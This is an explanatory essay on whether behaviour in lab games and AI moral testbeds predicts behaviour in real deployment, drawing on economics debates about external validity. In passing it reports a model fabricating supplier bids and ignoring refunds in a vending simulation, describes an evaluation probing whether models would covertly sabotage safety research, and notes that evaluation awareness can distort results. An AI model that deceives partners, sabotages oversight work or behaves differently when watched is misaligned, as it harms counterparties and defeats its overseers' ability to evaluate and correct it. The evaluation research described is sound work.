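# Whether ethical behavior in toy environments predicts behavior in real deployment

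## Games, simulated tests and what it means to predict behavior

Before a company lets an AI model act on its own, researchers usually test it in a setting where its mistakes do little harm. Tests of ethical behavior often use very simple settings, such as splitting a sum of money with a stranger, playing a text adventure, or working in a simulated office where another model writes the colleagues' emails. These are toy environments, simplified tests in which choices have little or no effect outside the test. A toy environment built to measure whether an AI model acts ethically is called a moral testbed. The results are meant to help researchers predict how the model will behave in deployment, when it is used by real users or on real systems.

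Suppose a language model gives away £5 of every £10 whenever a researcher runs the money-splitting game, and a company plans to let it handle purchasing or write code. The even splits might be a sign that the model will deal honestly with suppliers and won't fake a passing software test. But they might reflect little more than the many descriptions of the game in the model's training text.

Business simulations resemble real work more closely, but they raise the same doubt about whether behavior in a test predicts behavior in deployment. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring refunds. The article adds that this does not prove the model would do the same in a live business. In a live trial, Anthropic, which makes the Claude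 models, had the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage the inventory and set the prices for a small shop in its San Francisco office. Comparing these two cases can't isolate the effect of moving from simulation to reality, because the model changed along with the setting.

Economists faced this problem earlier in their studies of people. They had measured fairness and trust in laboratory games since the 1980s. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, questioned how well the results describe field behavior, which is what people do in ordinary life when they aren't knowingly taking part in an experiment.

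### Four games

Much of this research uses four games. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015), Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had 363 people in London play all four for stakes of £10. Partners were anonymous, and participants were paid for one game drawn at random.

In the dictator game, one player decides how to split £10 with another, who has no say, and the game then ends. A player who cares only about money gives nothing, so economists usually read a gift as altruism or as a liking for equal shares. In London, 37% of dictators gave nothing and 25% gave exactly half. Levitt and List put the average gift in the wider literature at about 20% of the sum.

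The ultimatum game lets the responder veto the proposer's offer. If the proposer offers £3 of the £10 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps £7 and the responder gets £3. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Only 3% of the London proposers offered nothing, and 37% offered half. Similar people offer far less in the dictator game, and the usual explanation is that ultimatum proposers fear a refusal. An ultimatum offer therefore reflects some prudence as well as any kindness.

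In the trust game, a sender starts with £10. Suppose she passes £4 to a receiver. The experimenter triples it to £12, and the receiver decides how much to return. If he returns £6, she finishes with £12 and he finishes with £6, but if he returns nothing, she has £6 and he has £12. Of the London receivers, 47% returned nothing.

In the public goods game, four players hold £10 each and decide at the same moment how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and splits it equally. A player's payoff is

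10 − *g* + 0.5 × *G*,

where *g* is her own contribution and *G* is the total from all four. Each £1 contributed becomes £2 and returns 50p to every player, its giver included, so the giver loses 50p on it while the group as a whole gains £1. If everyone puts in £10, the fund grows from £40 to £80 and each player leaves with £20. If one player holds back, the fund grows from £30 to £60, the three contributors get £15 each, and the one who held back walks away with £25. In London 21% contributed nothing and another 21% contributed everything. When groups play many rounds, contributions often slide toward zero.

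Researchers can give these games to a language model almost unchanged by writing the rules into a prompt and recording the answer. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tests models on all four games and three other decision problems. A person who gives away £3 has £3 less to spend, but a model has no use for the money it keeps, so its "generosity" in a dictator game may not involve any sacrifice. This is one reason to test agents on tasks where the temptation comes from the job itself.

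### The parts of a moral testbed

A test for an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, needs a more elaborate setup than a game. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built to find out whether models would sabotage safety research.

The simulated test begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that give the model its role, in this case a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model, the evaluator, writes the user's messages and makes up the output when the tested model opens a file or runs a program. The tested model then faces a moral choice. It must help monitor or change the behavior of some AI system, sometimes itself, but it could quietly do the work badly to keep that system closer to the tested model's own values. Finally, another model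 grades the transcript using notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario.

The measured rate of misbehavior depends on the grader. When Souly and colleagues checked a subset of the transcripts that their grader had flagged as sabotage, every one was a false alarm. The rate also depends on what researchers count. Souly and colleagues' evaluator can rewind a conversation and try another approach, for instance after the tested model refuses, so one scenario may produce several branches. Researchers can then report how often the behavior appears in the last branch, in any branch, or on average across all branches, and these rates can differ.

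### Level, rank and direction

External validity is how far a result holds outside the setting in which researchers obtained it. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, point out that people use the term for two claims. The weaker claim is that a factor that causes an effect in the laboratory also causes it elsewhere, and the stronger adds that the effect is the same size. A test may predict any of three things: level (how often a behavior occurs), rank (who does it more) and direction (whether a change makes it rise or fall).

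Suppose three models misbehave in 10%, 20% and 30% of test runs, but in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of real uses. The test ranks the models correctly but overstates how often they misbehave by a factor of 100. A company could rely on it to choose the best-behaved model, but not to decide how many people it needs to handle incidents. Over a million uses of the worst model, the company would prepare for 300,000 incidents and see 3,000.

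A test predicts direction if, when a model's test rate changes, its rate in real use changes the same way. Suppose the developer retrains the worst model and its test rate drops from 30% to 15%. If its rate in real use drops too, even just from 0.3% to 0.25%, the test predicted the direction correctly. But the retraining may only have taught the model to behave well in situations that resemble the test, in which case the real rate could stay the same or rise. So a test can rank today's models perfectly and still mislead the developer about whether a fix worked.

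Kessler and Vesterlund set out what has to be true for direction to carry over, using a framework from the economists Armin Falk and James Heckman. Write the outcome as a function of everything that causes it:

*Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ).

A model's rate of misbehavior may depend on how much pressure the prompt puts on it to finish a task, and on everything else about the situation, such as the tools, the users and the length of the job. The direction of the effect of pressure carries over from a test to deployment if more pressure always moves the rate the same way, whatever the other factors are. The size of the effect carries over only under conditions that are demanding for any behavior, human or machine. The effect must not depend on the other factors, and each extra unit of pressure must add the same amount of misbehavior.

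AI researchers draw similar distinctions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) grade their forecasts on "directional accuracy" and on "rate calibration", which is how close the predicted rate comes to the real one. They also explain why a hundredfold gap between test and real failure rates does not necessarily mean the test was careless. Developers often choose test prompts that are likely to make a model fail, so failures are far more common in tests than in ordinary traffic.

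A wrong level can be corrected if the error is stable. If the factor had been 100 for every earlier model, dividing the next model's test score by 100 would give a decent forecast. Williams and colleagues built such a conversion from earlier models as a comparison for their own method. It works only while new models relate to the test in the same way as the old ones did.

### How to read a correlation

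Most of the human evidence comes as lab–field correlations, which relate a choice in a laboratory game, such as how much to give, to the same people's behavior outside it. Researchers compute the correlation by converting each person's gift to the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average, doing the same for the outside behavior, multiplying the two numbers for each person, and averaging the products. The result lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying every gift by 100 leaves it unchanged, which is why the three imaginary models have a correlation of exactly 1 despite the huge error in level. A correlation is roughly evidence about rank and gives no information about level.

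Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one measure that the other accounts for. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) cite an average correlation of 0.14 from earlier research, which means that game choices account for about 2% of the differences in how people behave in the field. They found a correlation of 0.65 with the dictator game most similar to the charity collection they wanted to predict, which raises the share to about 42%.

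If we pick two people at random and guess that the one who gave more in the game will also give more outside it, we would be right about 54% of the time with a correlation of 0.14 and about 72% of the time with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These figures assume that both measures follow a bell curve. Real donations don't, since many people give nothing, but the figures still give a fair idea of the difference between the two correlations.

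A low correlation can also come from noisy measurement. Someone who gives nothing to a charity collector may be stingy, or may be late for a train. If chance accounts for half the variance in each measure, a true correlation of 0.28 will show up as 0.14. This matters for the London study, which observed each person only once, in a single field situation.

### Many people, few models

Noise of this sort is much less of a problem with AI models. A researcher can run the same scenario on the same model a thousand times, and each run can start with no memory of the last, which is impossible for an economist measuring a person's generosity. If the model misbehaves in 10% of 1,000 runs, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way.

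Testing *rank* requires comparing models, and there are few models to compare. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) has complete public goods results for eleven. With eleven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Three models are too few for a useful significance test, because they can be ranked in only six orders and a worthless test will get the order right one time in six. Human studies have the same problem to a lesser degree. The largest field situation in the London study had 73 usable participants, so a correlation there would have to reach about 0.23, still well above the average correlation of 0.14.

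In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) measured attitudes to risk in 547 people and 54 models. They sampled both across models and within each model, asking most questions ten times. Only 29 models were capable and consistent enough to keep, and those are not independent subjects, because their scores loosely cluster by developer. Models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so a tenth model from the same company adds less information than a tenth unrelated person would.

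A thousand runs of one prompt precisely estimate how a model responds to that prompt only. Dong and colleagues reworded each of their games in many ways without changing the payoffs, and found that a model's pattern of choices under some wordings was often a poor predictor of its choices under another. For forecasting behavior in deployment, a hundred different scenarios run ten times each are probably more useful than one scenario run a thousand times.

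AI developers can test the same model they intend to release, which gives them an advantage over economists who study students to draw conclusions about different people, such as shoppers or traders. Developers can also run the model through two versions of a scenario that differ in a single detail, without the first run affecting the second. This makes AI tests well suited to finding which way a change shifts the model's behavior in the test, but it doesn't establish whether the change has the same effect in real use.

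### Three views

The economists' argument has produced three main views of what such tests can predict. Levitt and List argue that laboratories differ from ordinary life in ways that alter moral behavior, such as closer scrutiny of each choice, so games tend to exaggerate how much people care about others. Colin Camerer, whose reply Kessler and Vesterlund summarize, argues that these differences change behavior less than the critics suggest, and that there is no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a particular setting fail to generalize. Wang and Navarro-Martinez argue that a game with no context predicts little about any specific situation, but predicts much more once researchers add that situation's relevant features.

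## The view that laboratory games misstate real behavior

Levitt and List argue that the strength of people's concern for others depends on the situation. Dictators in experiments give away a fifth of their money on average, but Levitt objected to concluding from this that people in general care about strangers to roughly that extent. In Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, he describes his work with List as a reaction to economists' willingness to accept "a number that comes out of a lab at face value".

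### Wealth and morality in one equation

Levitt and List model a person who chooses a single action. Her satisfaction, or utility, has two parts:

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

Here *a* is the action and *v* is the stakes, the amount of money involved. *W* is the payoff from wealth. *M* is the moral payoff, the good or bad feeling from the act, which differs from person to person. *M* depends on the harm the act does to others, which grows with the stakes. It also depends on *n*, the strength of the social norms or laws against the act, and on *s*, the scrutiny the person is under.

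If a choice has no moral side, such as picking between a stock fund and a bond fund, *M* drops out and she takes the more profitable option. Otherwise she gives up some money to avoid acting badly, and more when the norm is stronger or the scrutiny is closer. This is why a traveler tips in a restaurant she will never visit again, and probably tips more on a first date. If scrutiny is closer in the laboratory than in a market, and nothing else differs, the model predicts that laboratory results will overstate how kindly people act in the market.

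Whether the laboratory gets only the level wrong, or the rank as well, depends on whether scrutiny affects everyone alike. Suppose someone with £10 gives away £*x* and gets a moral payoff of *m*√*x*, where *m* is how much giving matters to her in that situation. The square root means that the first pound she gives brings more satisfaction than the fifth. She chooses *x* to maximize

10 − *x* + *m*√*x*.

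Giving slightly more costs her £1 per pound and adds *m*/(2√*x*) per pound to her moral payoff. She stops where the two are equal, so √*x* = *m*/2 and *x* = *m*²/4.

Person A has *m* = 3 whether or not anyone is looking. Person B cares more about appearances, with *m* = 4 in front of an observer and *m* = 1 in private.

| | Gift in front of an observer | Gift in private |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | £2.25 | £2.25 |
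| Person B | £4.00 | £0.25 |

Suppose person A gives nine times as much as person B in private, but B gives more when a researcher is watching. The researcher would rank B as more generous, and applying the same conversion factor to both amounts would not correct the order. The ranking of two AI models could be reversed in the same way if they differed in evaluation awareness, which is the counterpart of scrutiny in people.

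If privacy halves *m* for everyone, A's *m* goes from 3 to 1.5 and B's from 4 to 2. A's gift then falls from £2.25 to about £0.56, and B's from £4 to £1. Both laboratory gifts are four times as large as the private ones, but they still rank the two people correctly, and dividing them by four gives the right amounts.

### Scrutiny and anonymity

People in a laboratory know that an experimenter will record and study what they do. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues tested how much this matters by running a dictator game in which even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Under the usual conditions, 22 of 48 dictators (46%) gave at least $3 of their $10. With full anonymity, only 12 of 77 (16%) did. Levitt and List acknowledge that later data from other researchers cast doubt on this result. They also note that participants may take elaborate secrecy as a sign that the experimenter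 expects them to be selfish.

List and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to contribute to a public good. To hide these decisions from the experimenter, they had each participant answer "no" if she had declined or if her mother was born in the first half of the year, so the experimenter couldn't tell which was true. More people contributed as their decisions became less anonymous.

Participants may also give because they think the experimenter wants them to. Kremer (2024), in *Generalizing from Lab Experiments*, a student term paper, imagines a dictator game in which nobody wants to give. If 40% of dictators believe the experimenter expects an even split, 60% believe the experimenter expects nothing, and everyone complies, the average gift is 20% of the sum, which is about the average in real experiments. The real average is therefore consistent with this explanation, though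 the example doesn't show that real dictators think this way.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports this view. On a British fruit farm, the pay scheme meant that each worker's fast picking lowered the others' pay. Workers held back for their colleagues' sake only when those colleagues could see how much they picked. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2013) describes a dictator game that Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran both in a laboratory and in the field, where players didn't know they were in an experiment. Laboratory players gave substantial amounts, while every player in the field kept all the money.

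### Context, stakes and participants

The wording of a game can affect how people play as much as its payoffs do. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each earns more individually by betraying the other. Players betray each other far more often when researchers call it the "Wall Street" game than when they call it the "Community" game.

Players' experience outside the laboratory also shapes how they play, and researchers can't control it as they can a game's wording. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies, behavior varied enormously. The Orma of Kenya likened the public goods game to the *harambee*, in which households contribute to a road or a school, and they gave generously. Similarly, someone who deals with the same people every week may treat a one-off game as the start of a relationship.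 She would then be giving to protect her reputation, and the experimenter would mistake this for kindness.

The evidence on stakes is less clear. When Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues raised the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100, the median offer fell from 40% of the sum to 20%, though the gift itself rose from $4 to $20. Another study found no noticeable difference between $10 and $40. In the worked example, a person with *m* = 4 gives £4 whether she has £10 or £100, because the moral payoff there ignores the stakes. The larger gifts in Carpenter's study fit Levitt and List's assumption that higher stakes increase the moral penalty for selfishness as well as the profit from it.

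Laboratory games may also misstate behavior because the people who volunteer for them differ from those who don't. Robert Slonim and colleagues invited students from an introductory economics class of 892 to a laboratory experiment. Al-Ubaydli and List report that those who came tended to have less money and more free time, and that they did voluntary work more often, though not for more hours in total. If volunteers are unusually helpful, their choices will exaggerate how helpful everyone else is. But Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman found that students who played dictator games during class gave more than students who had volunteered to come to a laboratory, so studying volunteers can also understate how generous other people are.

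Testing professionals doesn't settle whether laboratory games reflect real behavior. Fehr and List found that chief executives in Costa Rica were considerably more trusting and trustworthy in a trust game than students were. The executives may be more trusting in daily life, or they may be more sensitive to being observed or too rich to care about the game's stakes.

### Limits on choices and time

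A dictator game normally lets a player give money but not take it, so the most selfish choice is to keep everything. List (2007) and Nicholas Bardsley (2008) ran separate experiments that also let players take money. In the version that Levitt and List describe, a player with $10 may give away any part of it or take up to $10 from the other person. Players who can take money give little.

This is hard to explain if gifts only measure how much people want others to have. Suppose a player prefers giving $3 to giving nothing. When the experimenter adds the option to take, she can still make either choice, with the same payoffs as before. If she now gives nothing, her earlier gift must have depended on how a refusal would look, to herself or to others. Keeping the $10 is the meanest choice available in the first game, but it shows restraint when she could also have taken money. In the equation,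 the new option weakens the norm *n* against keeping the money.

Outside a laboratory, people can also avoid being asked to share, for example by crossing the road when they see a beggar. Edward Lazear and colleagues let people opt out of a dictator game, and some paid to do so. The researchers concluded that most people who share do so without really wanting to.

A laboratory session usually takes about an hour, which may be too short to show how long kindness lasts. Uri Gneezy and List gave some workers in a real six-hour job a gift on top of their expected pay. These workers worked harder than the others at first, but Al-Ubaydli and List report that the effect was gone by the fourth hour. If the experiment had stopped after an hour, generous pay would have appeared to produce lasting effort.

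### The sports-card dealers

The best-known experiment behind this view compares dealers who knew they were in an experiment with dealers who didn't. List (2005) ran it at sports-card shows in the United States, as reported in *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*. A card's value depends on small flaws that ordinary buyers can't judge, so a dealer can accept a high price and hand over a poor card.

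Dealers first played an abstract game in which a buyer offered a price and the seller chose a quality. They gave higher quality for higher offers, much as students do, though the rules didn't require it. List then set up a laboratory market in a room beside the show, where 30 dealers sold real cards face to face. Each dealer met two buyers who wanted the same 1990 Frank Thomas baseball card. One offered $20 for a grade 9 card, and the other offered $65 for a grade 10, the top grade. On the show floor, buyers made the same two offers to 50 dealers who did not know they were in a study. A professional grading company later graded every card.

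| Setting | Average grade at $20 | Average grade at $65 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory market | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Show floor | 7.1 | 8.2 |

Buyers who offered the higher price got a card about one grade better in both settings, so the laboratory result had the right direction overall. But at each price, buyers on the floor got a card about one grade worse than in the laboratory. List estimates that the $65 offer bought a card worth about $41 in the laboratory and about $20 on the floor.

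Local and non-local dealers behaved alike in the laboratory but differently on the show floor. Local dealers had a reputation to protect because they came to the area's shows regularly or had a shop or website. On the floor, when paid $65 instead of $20, they supplied cards about 1.5 grades better. Non-local dealers supplied cards only about 0.2 of a grade better, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

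To test whether local dealers are simply kinder, List used a change in the market for old sports tickets. At first no company graded tickets, so buyers couldn't reliably prove that a dealer had sold them a bad one. During this time, neither local nor non-local dealers gave better tickets to buyers who offered $30 than to those who offered $10. After the grading company announced in April 2003 that it would start grading tickets, local dealers began to reward higher offers, but non-local dealers still didn't. Local dealers presumably changed because customers could now prove that a ticket was bad, not because the dealers had become kinder.

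The dealers' honesty changed even more than their generosity. In the laboratory market, dealers made a specific claim about a card's grade in 10 of 60 sales, and all 10 cards were at least as good as promised, so a forecast based on those sales would have included no false claims. On the floor, local dealers made such claims in 27 of 70 sales, and the card was as good as promised in 12. Non-local dealers made them in 26 of 30 sales, and the card was as good as promised in 3. Some of the false claims may have been honest mistakes, but dealers in the laboratory were judging the same kind of card and never overstated its grade.

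### Camerer's reanalysis

Camerer reanalyzed the data. According to Al-Ubaydli and List, he accepted that dealers supplied lower quality on the floor than in the laboratory for the same prices. He disputed how strongly quality responded to price. He focused on the non-local dealers, who had the least reason to protect a reputation, and Kremer reports that he found no statistically significant difference between their response to price in the laboratory and on the floor. When he applied different statistical tests, some of the original results also became only marginally significant.

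Al-Ubaydli and List reply that Camerer discarded most of the data, including the ticket sales in which neither group of dealers rewarded a higher price. They object that economists rarely use two of his three tests. They also got different results when they tried to repeat two of the three, though they concede that this doesn't substantially affect his argument.

The finding about level still holds despite the dispute. Kremer also requested the data, and a simple regression showed a difference between the laboratory and the floor that was significant at 1%. Camerer's point about the response to price is harder to judge because it rests on nine non-local dealers in the laboratory market and fifteen on the floor. A test with so few dealers could easily miss a real difference, so his result is weak evidence that they behaved the same way in both places. The ticket sales support List's reading,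 but he ran no laboratory market for tickets to compare them with.

Selection, as well as scrutiny, may explain part of the drop in quality. Levitt and List report that dealers who had declined to join the laboratory experiment were less generous on the floor than those who had agreed. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the numbers were small.

### Where laboratory results still hold

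Al-Ubaydli and List describe the laboratory as well suited to finding whether a change raises or lowers a behavior, and poorly suited to measuring exact amounts. The example of A and B shows how an experiment can get the direction of an effect right while ranking people wrongly. Suppose a charity's appeal adds 1 to everyone's *m*. In front of an observer, A's gift rises from £2.25 to £4 and B's from £4 to £6.25. In private, A's rises by the same amount and B's goes from £0.25 to £1. A researcher who saw only the observed gifts would wrongly conclude that B is more generous, but would be right that the appeal increases giving in private too. That second conclusion would also be wrong if the appeal worked only by making people worry about what the observer thinks.

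Laboratory games may also make people look less kind than they are, since people may behave better in front of their children or on television than they do for an experimenter. Levitt found no discrimination against Black or female contestants on the televised game show *The Weakest Link*, and Levitt and List suggest that this is partly because the contestants were on camera. They are also cautious about generalizing from real markets, since findings about card traders may not apply to other people.

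On this view, laboratory results can therefore match behavior in the field when the conditions match. In a companion paper that Kremer quotes, Levitt and List expect people to act more alike in two settings the more closely those settings match on the relevant economic and psychological factors. They add that the laboratory and many field settings rarely match on those factors.

List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, goes further in defending laboratory experiments and denies that the success of field experiments discredits them. He argues that the two kinds of experiment estimate different quantities, so a gap between their results needn't mean that either is wrong. Suppose players in a dictator game give 2.5% more when giving becomes 1% cheaper. This is a real finding about dictator games, but a government may not be able to use it to predict how much more people would donate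 after a tax break.

In one of his own studies, List recorded how often sellers in an open-air market cheated on an agreement to keep their prices up. Al-Ubaydli and List write that sellers cheated more when they didn't know they were in an experiment than in market experiments they knew about. Abstract laboratory games with neutral wording came closest to the real rate of cheating. But among 17 sellers whom List observed both in the market and in experiments they knew about, these games were poor at predicting which sellers would cheat. Sellers' behavior in experiments that described the market or took place in it was the best predictor. Seventeen sellers are too few to settle the point, and the abstract games may have matched the overall rate by luck.

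## The view that laboratory findings usually carry over

Camerer replied to Levitt and List in a 2011 working paper, *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*. He argues that most economists don't run experiments to forecast behavior in a particular place. When they do want such a forecast, they can make the laboratory resemble that place, and he thinks the record shows that this usually works.

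### General principles and particular forecasts

Camerer distinguishes a policy view of experiments from a scientific view. In the policy view, an experiment should help predict how a policy will work in a particular setting. A city that wants to know how much a tax break would raise donations needs data on people like its residents, making choices like theirs. In the scientific view, an experiment adds evidence about how some factor, such as price or anonymity, affects behavior in general. A researcher who wants to know whether people reject unfair offers doesn't have to recreate a real bargaining setting, such as a car dealership. Kessler and Vesterlund quote Camerer as calling the question of whether the laboratory generalizes to the field "both irrelevant and often unknowable and distracting" for this kind of work.

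Kessler and Vesterlund also defend laboratory work, but they think the scientific view goes too far. A principle isn't general if it fails in other settings with similar characteristics. In their opinion, an experimenter who expects an effect to change sign outside the laboratory shouldn't run the experiment. The scientific view is also little help to a company testing an AI model before release, because the company has a particular setting in mind.

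Camerer's next argument does apply to such a company. He says the features Levitt and List complain about are mostly habits. Experimenters usually watch openly, describe choices abstractly, recruit student volunteers and pay modest sums, but they could recruit traders, name the goods or pay more. He makes an exception only for open observation, which US rules on human subjects require.

He adds that the laboratory doesn't have to match the field in every respect. Students in a currency-trading experiment don't need to trade like professionals, as long as the difference between students and professionals is about the same in the laboratory as it would be on a trading floor. A researcher who knows the size of that difference can correct for it.

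Field studies can also fail to generalize to other field settings. Camerer compared estimates of how much more heavily people weigh losses than equal gains (loss aversion) and of how strongly they prefer immediate rewards. Two estimates from the same kind of setting, laboratory or field, differed about as much as a laboratory estimate differed from a field one. Kessler and Vesterlund doubt that this pattern holds for generosity, which depends heavily on who is asking and for what. They compare predicting all of a person's charitable acts from one measure of generosity to predicting her demand for every product from her demand for one.

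### Camerer's count of the evidence

Camerer also reviewed studies that allow a comparison between laboratory and field. According to Kremer's summary, six studies besides the sports-card experiment closely matched the two settings, and only one of them gave conclusive evidence of a difference. In looser comparisons, laboratory and field results agreed well in more than 20 cases and differed greatly in two. Camerer concludes that there is no replicated evidence of laboratory results failing to generalize when researchers deliberately match the important features.

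This way of counting treats a difference that isn't statistically significant as agreement, and small studies often miss real differences. If behavior differed between laboratory and field in all six matched settings, and each study had a 30% chance of detecting the difference, the six studies would still produce at most one significant difference about 42% of the time. Kremer found a possible example in List's open-air market, where Camerer had dismissed the higher rate of cheating because List reported no significance test for it. Kremer obtained the data, ran a regression and found a difference significant at the 5% level.

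Al-Ubaydli and List reply that many studies have found that being watched changes moral behavior. In one, charitable gifts were 25% higher when people gave in public. In another, letting others see who had joined a scheme that benefited the public tripled the number of people who joined, an effect more than four times that of a $25 payment. These results don't refute Camerer's narrow claim, which covers only closely matched comparisons, but they make his exception for open observation much more important, because observation is the feature that experimenters find hardest to remove.

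Camerer doubts that observation matters much. He argues that it would distort results only if participants agreed on what the experimenter wanted and would give up money to provide it. Kremer's imaginary dictators, who disagree about what the experimenter expects, show that agreement isn't necessary. Camerer also expects any wish to please the experimenter to fade as stakes rise, and cites a review of 74 studies in which higher pay made little difference. Kremer points out that most of those studies measured performance on tasks, where doing well both pleases the experimenter and earns more money. Only two raised the stakes in a dictator game, and in both, people gave less, as we would expect if some of the giving had been meant to please the experimenter.

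The two sides are closer on what dictator games measure. In 2004 Camerer and Ernst Fehr described these games as a measure of pure altruism. By 2011 Camerer had accepted evidence that people also give to feel good about themselves or to appear well-mannered. Al-Ubaydli and List welcome this as a change of mind.

### What control adds

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, defend the laboratory because it lets researchers isolate causes. Their main example is whether workers work harder in return for generous wages. Researchers can't easily test this with data from real firms, because effort is hard to observe and a well-paid worker may simply be more productive, work for a larger firm or hope for a promotion.

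The gift-exchange game removes these other explanations. One participant plays a firm and offers a wage to another, who plays a worker. A worker who accepts chooses how much effort to make. More effort costs the worker money and benefits the firm, and the firm can't punish a worker who does the minimum. A worker who cared only about money would therefore do the minimum at any wage, and a firm that expected this would pay as little as possible. But in many experiments, higher wages have led to more effort, even when the payments were worth three months' income.

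The dispute over this game is partly about how much the laboratory result was supposed to show. Camerer counts the first hour of Gneezy and List's job experiment, before the extra effort faded, as confirming the laboratory result. Al-Ubaydli and List object that the original laboratory experimenters had offered their result as support for a theory of unemployment that holds only if the extra effort lasts.

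Falk and Heckman also question whether field evidence is more realistic in any useful sense. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether nurses would work harder after a raise. Students in a laboratory differ from nurses in many ways, but so do sports-card dealers in a field experiment. Without a model of which differences matter, the hospital can't tell which group better predicts how nurses would behave. By the same reasoning, a trial of an AI agent in a real shop isn't automatically better evidence about a coding assistant than a simulated office is.

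Al-Ubaydli and List argue that the choice between laboratory and field experiments depends on how widely we trust their results to apply. If results hold widely, neither method has an advantage. If they hold only in very similar settings, field experiments are more useful, because their results would probably apply to other real markets, while laboratory results would apply only to other laboratories. They accept that some findings do hold widely. In Vernon Smith's laboratory markets, prices soon settled near the level that standard theory predicts, and List found much the same in a real marketplace. However, they expect findings to carry over this well mainly where moral concerns are absent, which excludes most of what a moral testbed measures.

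Falk and Heckman think most other objections are reasons to run more laboratory experiments. Researchers can vary the stakes, study scrutiny by comparing fully anonymous choices with choices made on video, and collect detailed information on who volunteers. Al-Ubaydli and List are less confident about volunteers, because the people who sign up may be those who expect to benefit from the treatment. Camerer suggests correcting for this statistically, paying participants more, or studying groups in which nearly everyone agrees to participate. Al-Ubaydli and List consider these remedies ineffective in many settings, although they admit they have found little evidence of selection in their own field work.

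### When the direction changes

Kessler and Vesterlund think the argument about exact amounts is irrelevant to most experiments, which test whether something raises or lowers a behavior. They know of no evidence that the laboratory features in dispute, such as scrutiny, reverse the direction of an effect. But their chapter describes two cases in which laboratory and field results pointed in opposite directions.

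One involves charity auctions in which even the losing bidders pay. These raised more money than other methods in the laboratory but less in the field. The laboratory experiments relied on the assumption that everyone would take part, but many real donors stayed away. The other involves Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. These raised less than sealed bids in the laboratory but more in the field. The price fell by about 1% or 2% of its maximum every second in the laboratory, and by about 5% a day in the field. Elena Katok and Anthony Kwasnica then produced both results in a laboratory by changing how fast the price fell.

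Kessler and Vesterlund attribute these reversals to missing features of the decision, not to the laboratory itself. The auction experiments support this explanation, since researchers could reproduce the field result in a laboratory once they knew what to change. This is less reassuring for forecasters, who have to know in advance which features matter.

Al-Ubaydli and List describe two further cases that count against relying on the direction of laboratory effects. Laboratory studies had often found that violent films arouse aggression, but Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna found a larger effect in the opposite direction outside the laboratory, because people sitting in a cinema have less time to be violent. Kessler and Vesterlund had argued that a factor with no effect under tight control is unlikely to have one in a more complicated setting. But Rondeau and List found that announcing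 a large donor's gift to encourage others to give made little difference in the laboratory and worked well in a mailing to 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Defenders of this view argue instead that lab–field correlations may be weak because researchers measure behavior unreliably in both settings. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from chance. Researchers can estimate it by measuring everyone twice under the same conditions and correlating the two sets of scores.

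If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of field measure).

Suppose the true correlation between generosity in a game and generosity outside it is 0.40, the game has a reliability of 0.5, and the field measure, such as a single donation request, has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation would be 0.40 × √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.15. This is close to the average of 0.14 in earlier research, so the low average doesn't by itself show that behavior in games is only weakly related to real behavior.

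Averaging repeated measurements increases reliability, because chance errors tend to cancel out. The average of *k* equally good measurements, each with reliability *r*, has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Averaging eight rounds of the game would raise its reliability from 0.5 to 0.89, and averaging twelve donation requests would raise the field measure's reliability from 0.3 to 0.84. The observed correlation would then be about 0.35. Averaging only the game rounds would raise it to just 0.21, because the field measure would still be noisy.

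### Averaging many games

Researchers tested this idea on first-year psychology students at a Belgian university. They recruited 225 and kept 178, after removing those who didn't finish or failed attention checks. Each student played eight versions of three games: the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, and the commons dilemma, in which four players decide how much to take from a shared pool. The payoffs changed between versions. Students got no feedback on other players' choices, and the researchers paid them for one randomly chosen round.

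The students also completed twelve measures of helpful behavior. Some were requests for a commitment, such as leaving a name and address to register as a blood donor. Others covered past donations, environmental habits, volunteering and activism. The researchers calculated correlations with and without averaging the rounds, and with and without combining the twelve measures into one score.

| Game | One round, one behavior | Eight rounds, one behavior | One round, combined behaviors | Eight rounds, combined behaviors |
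|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Public goods game | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Commons dilemma | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

*The first three columns are averages over several correlations.*

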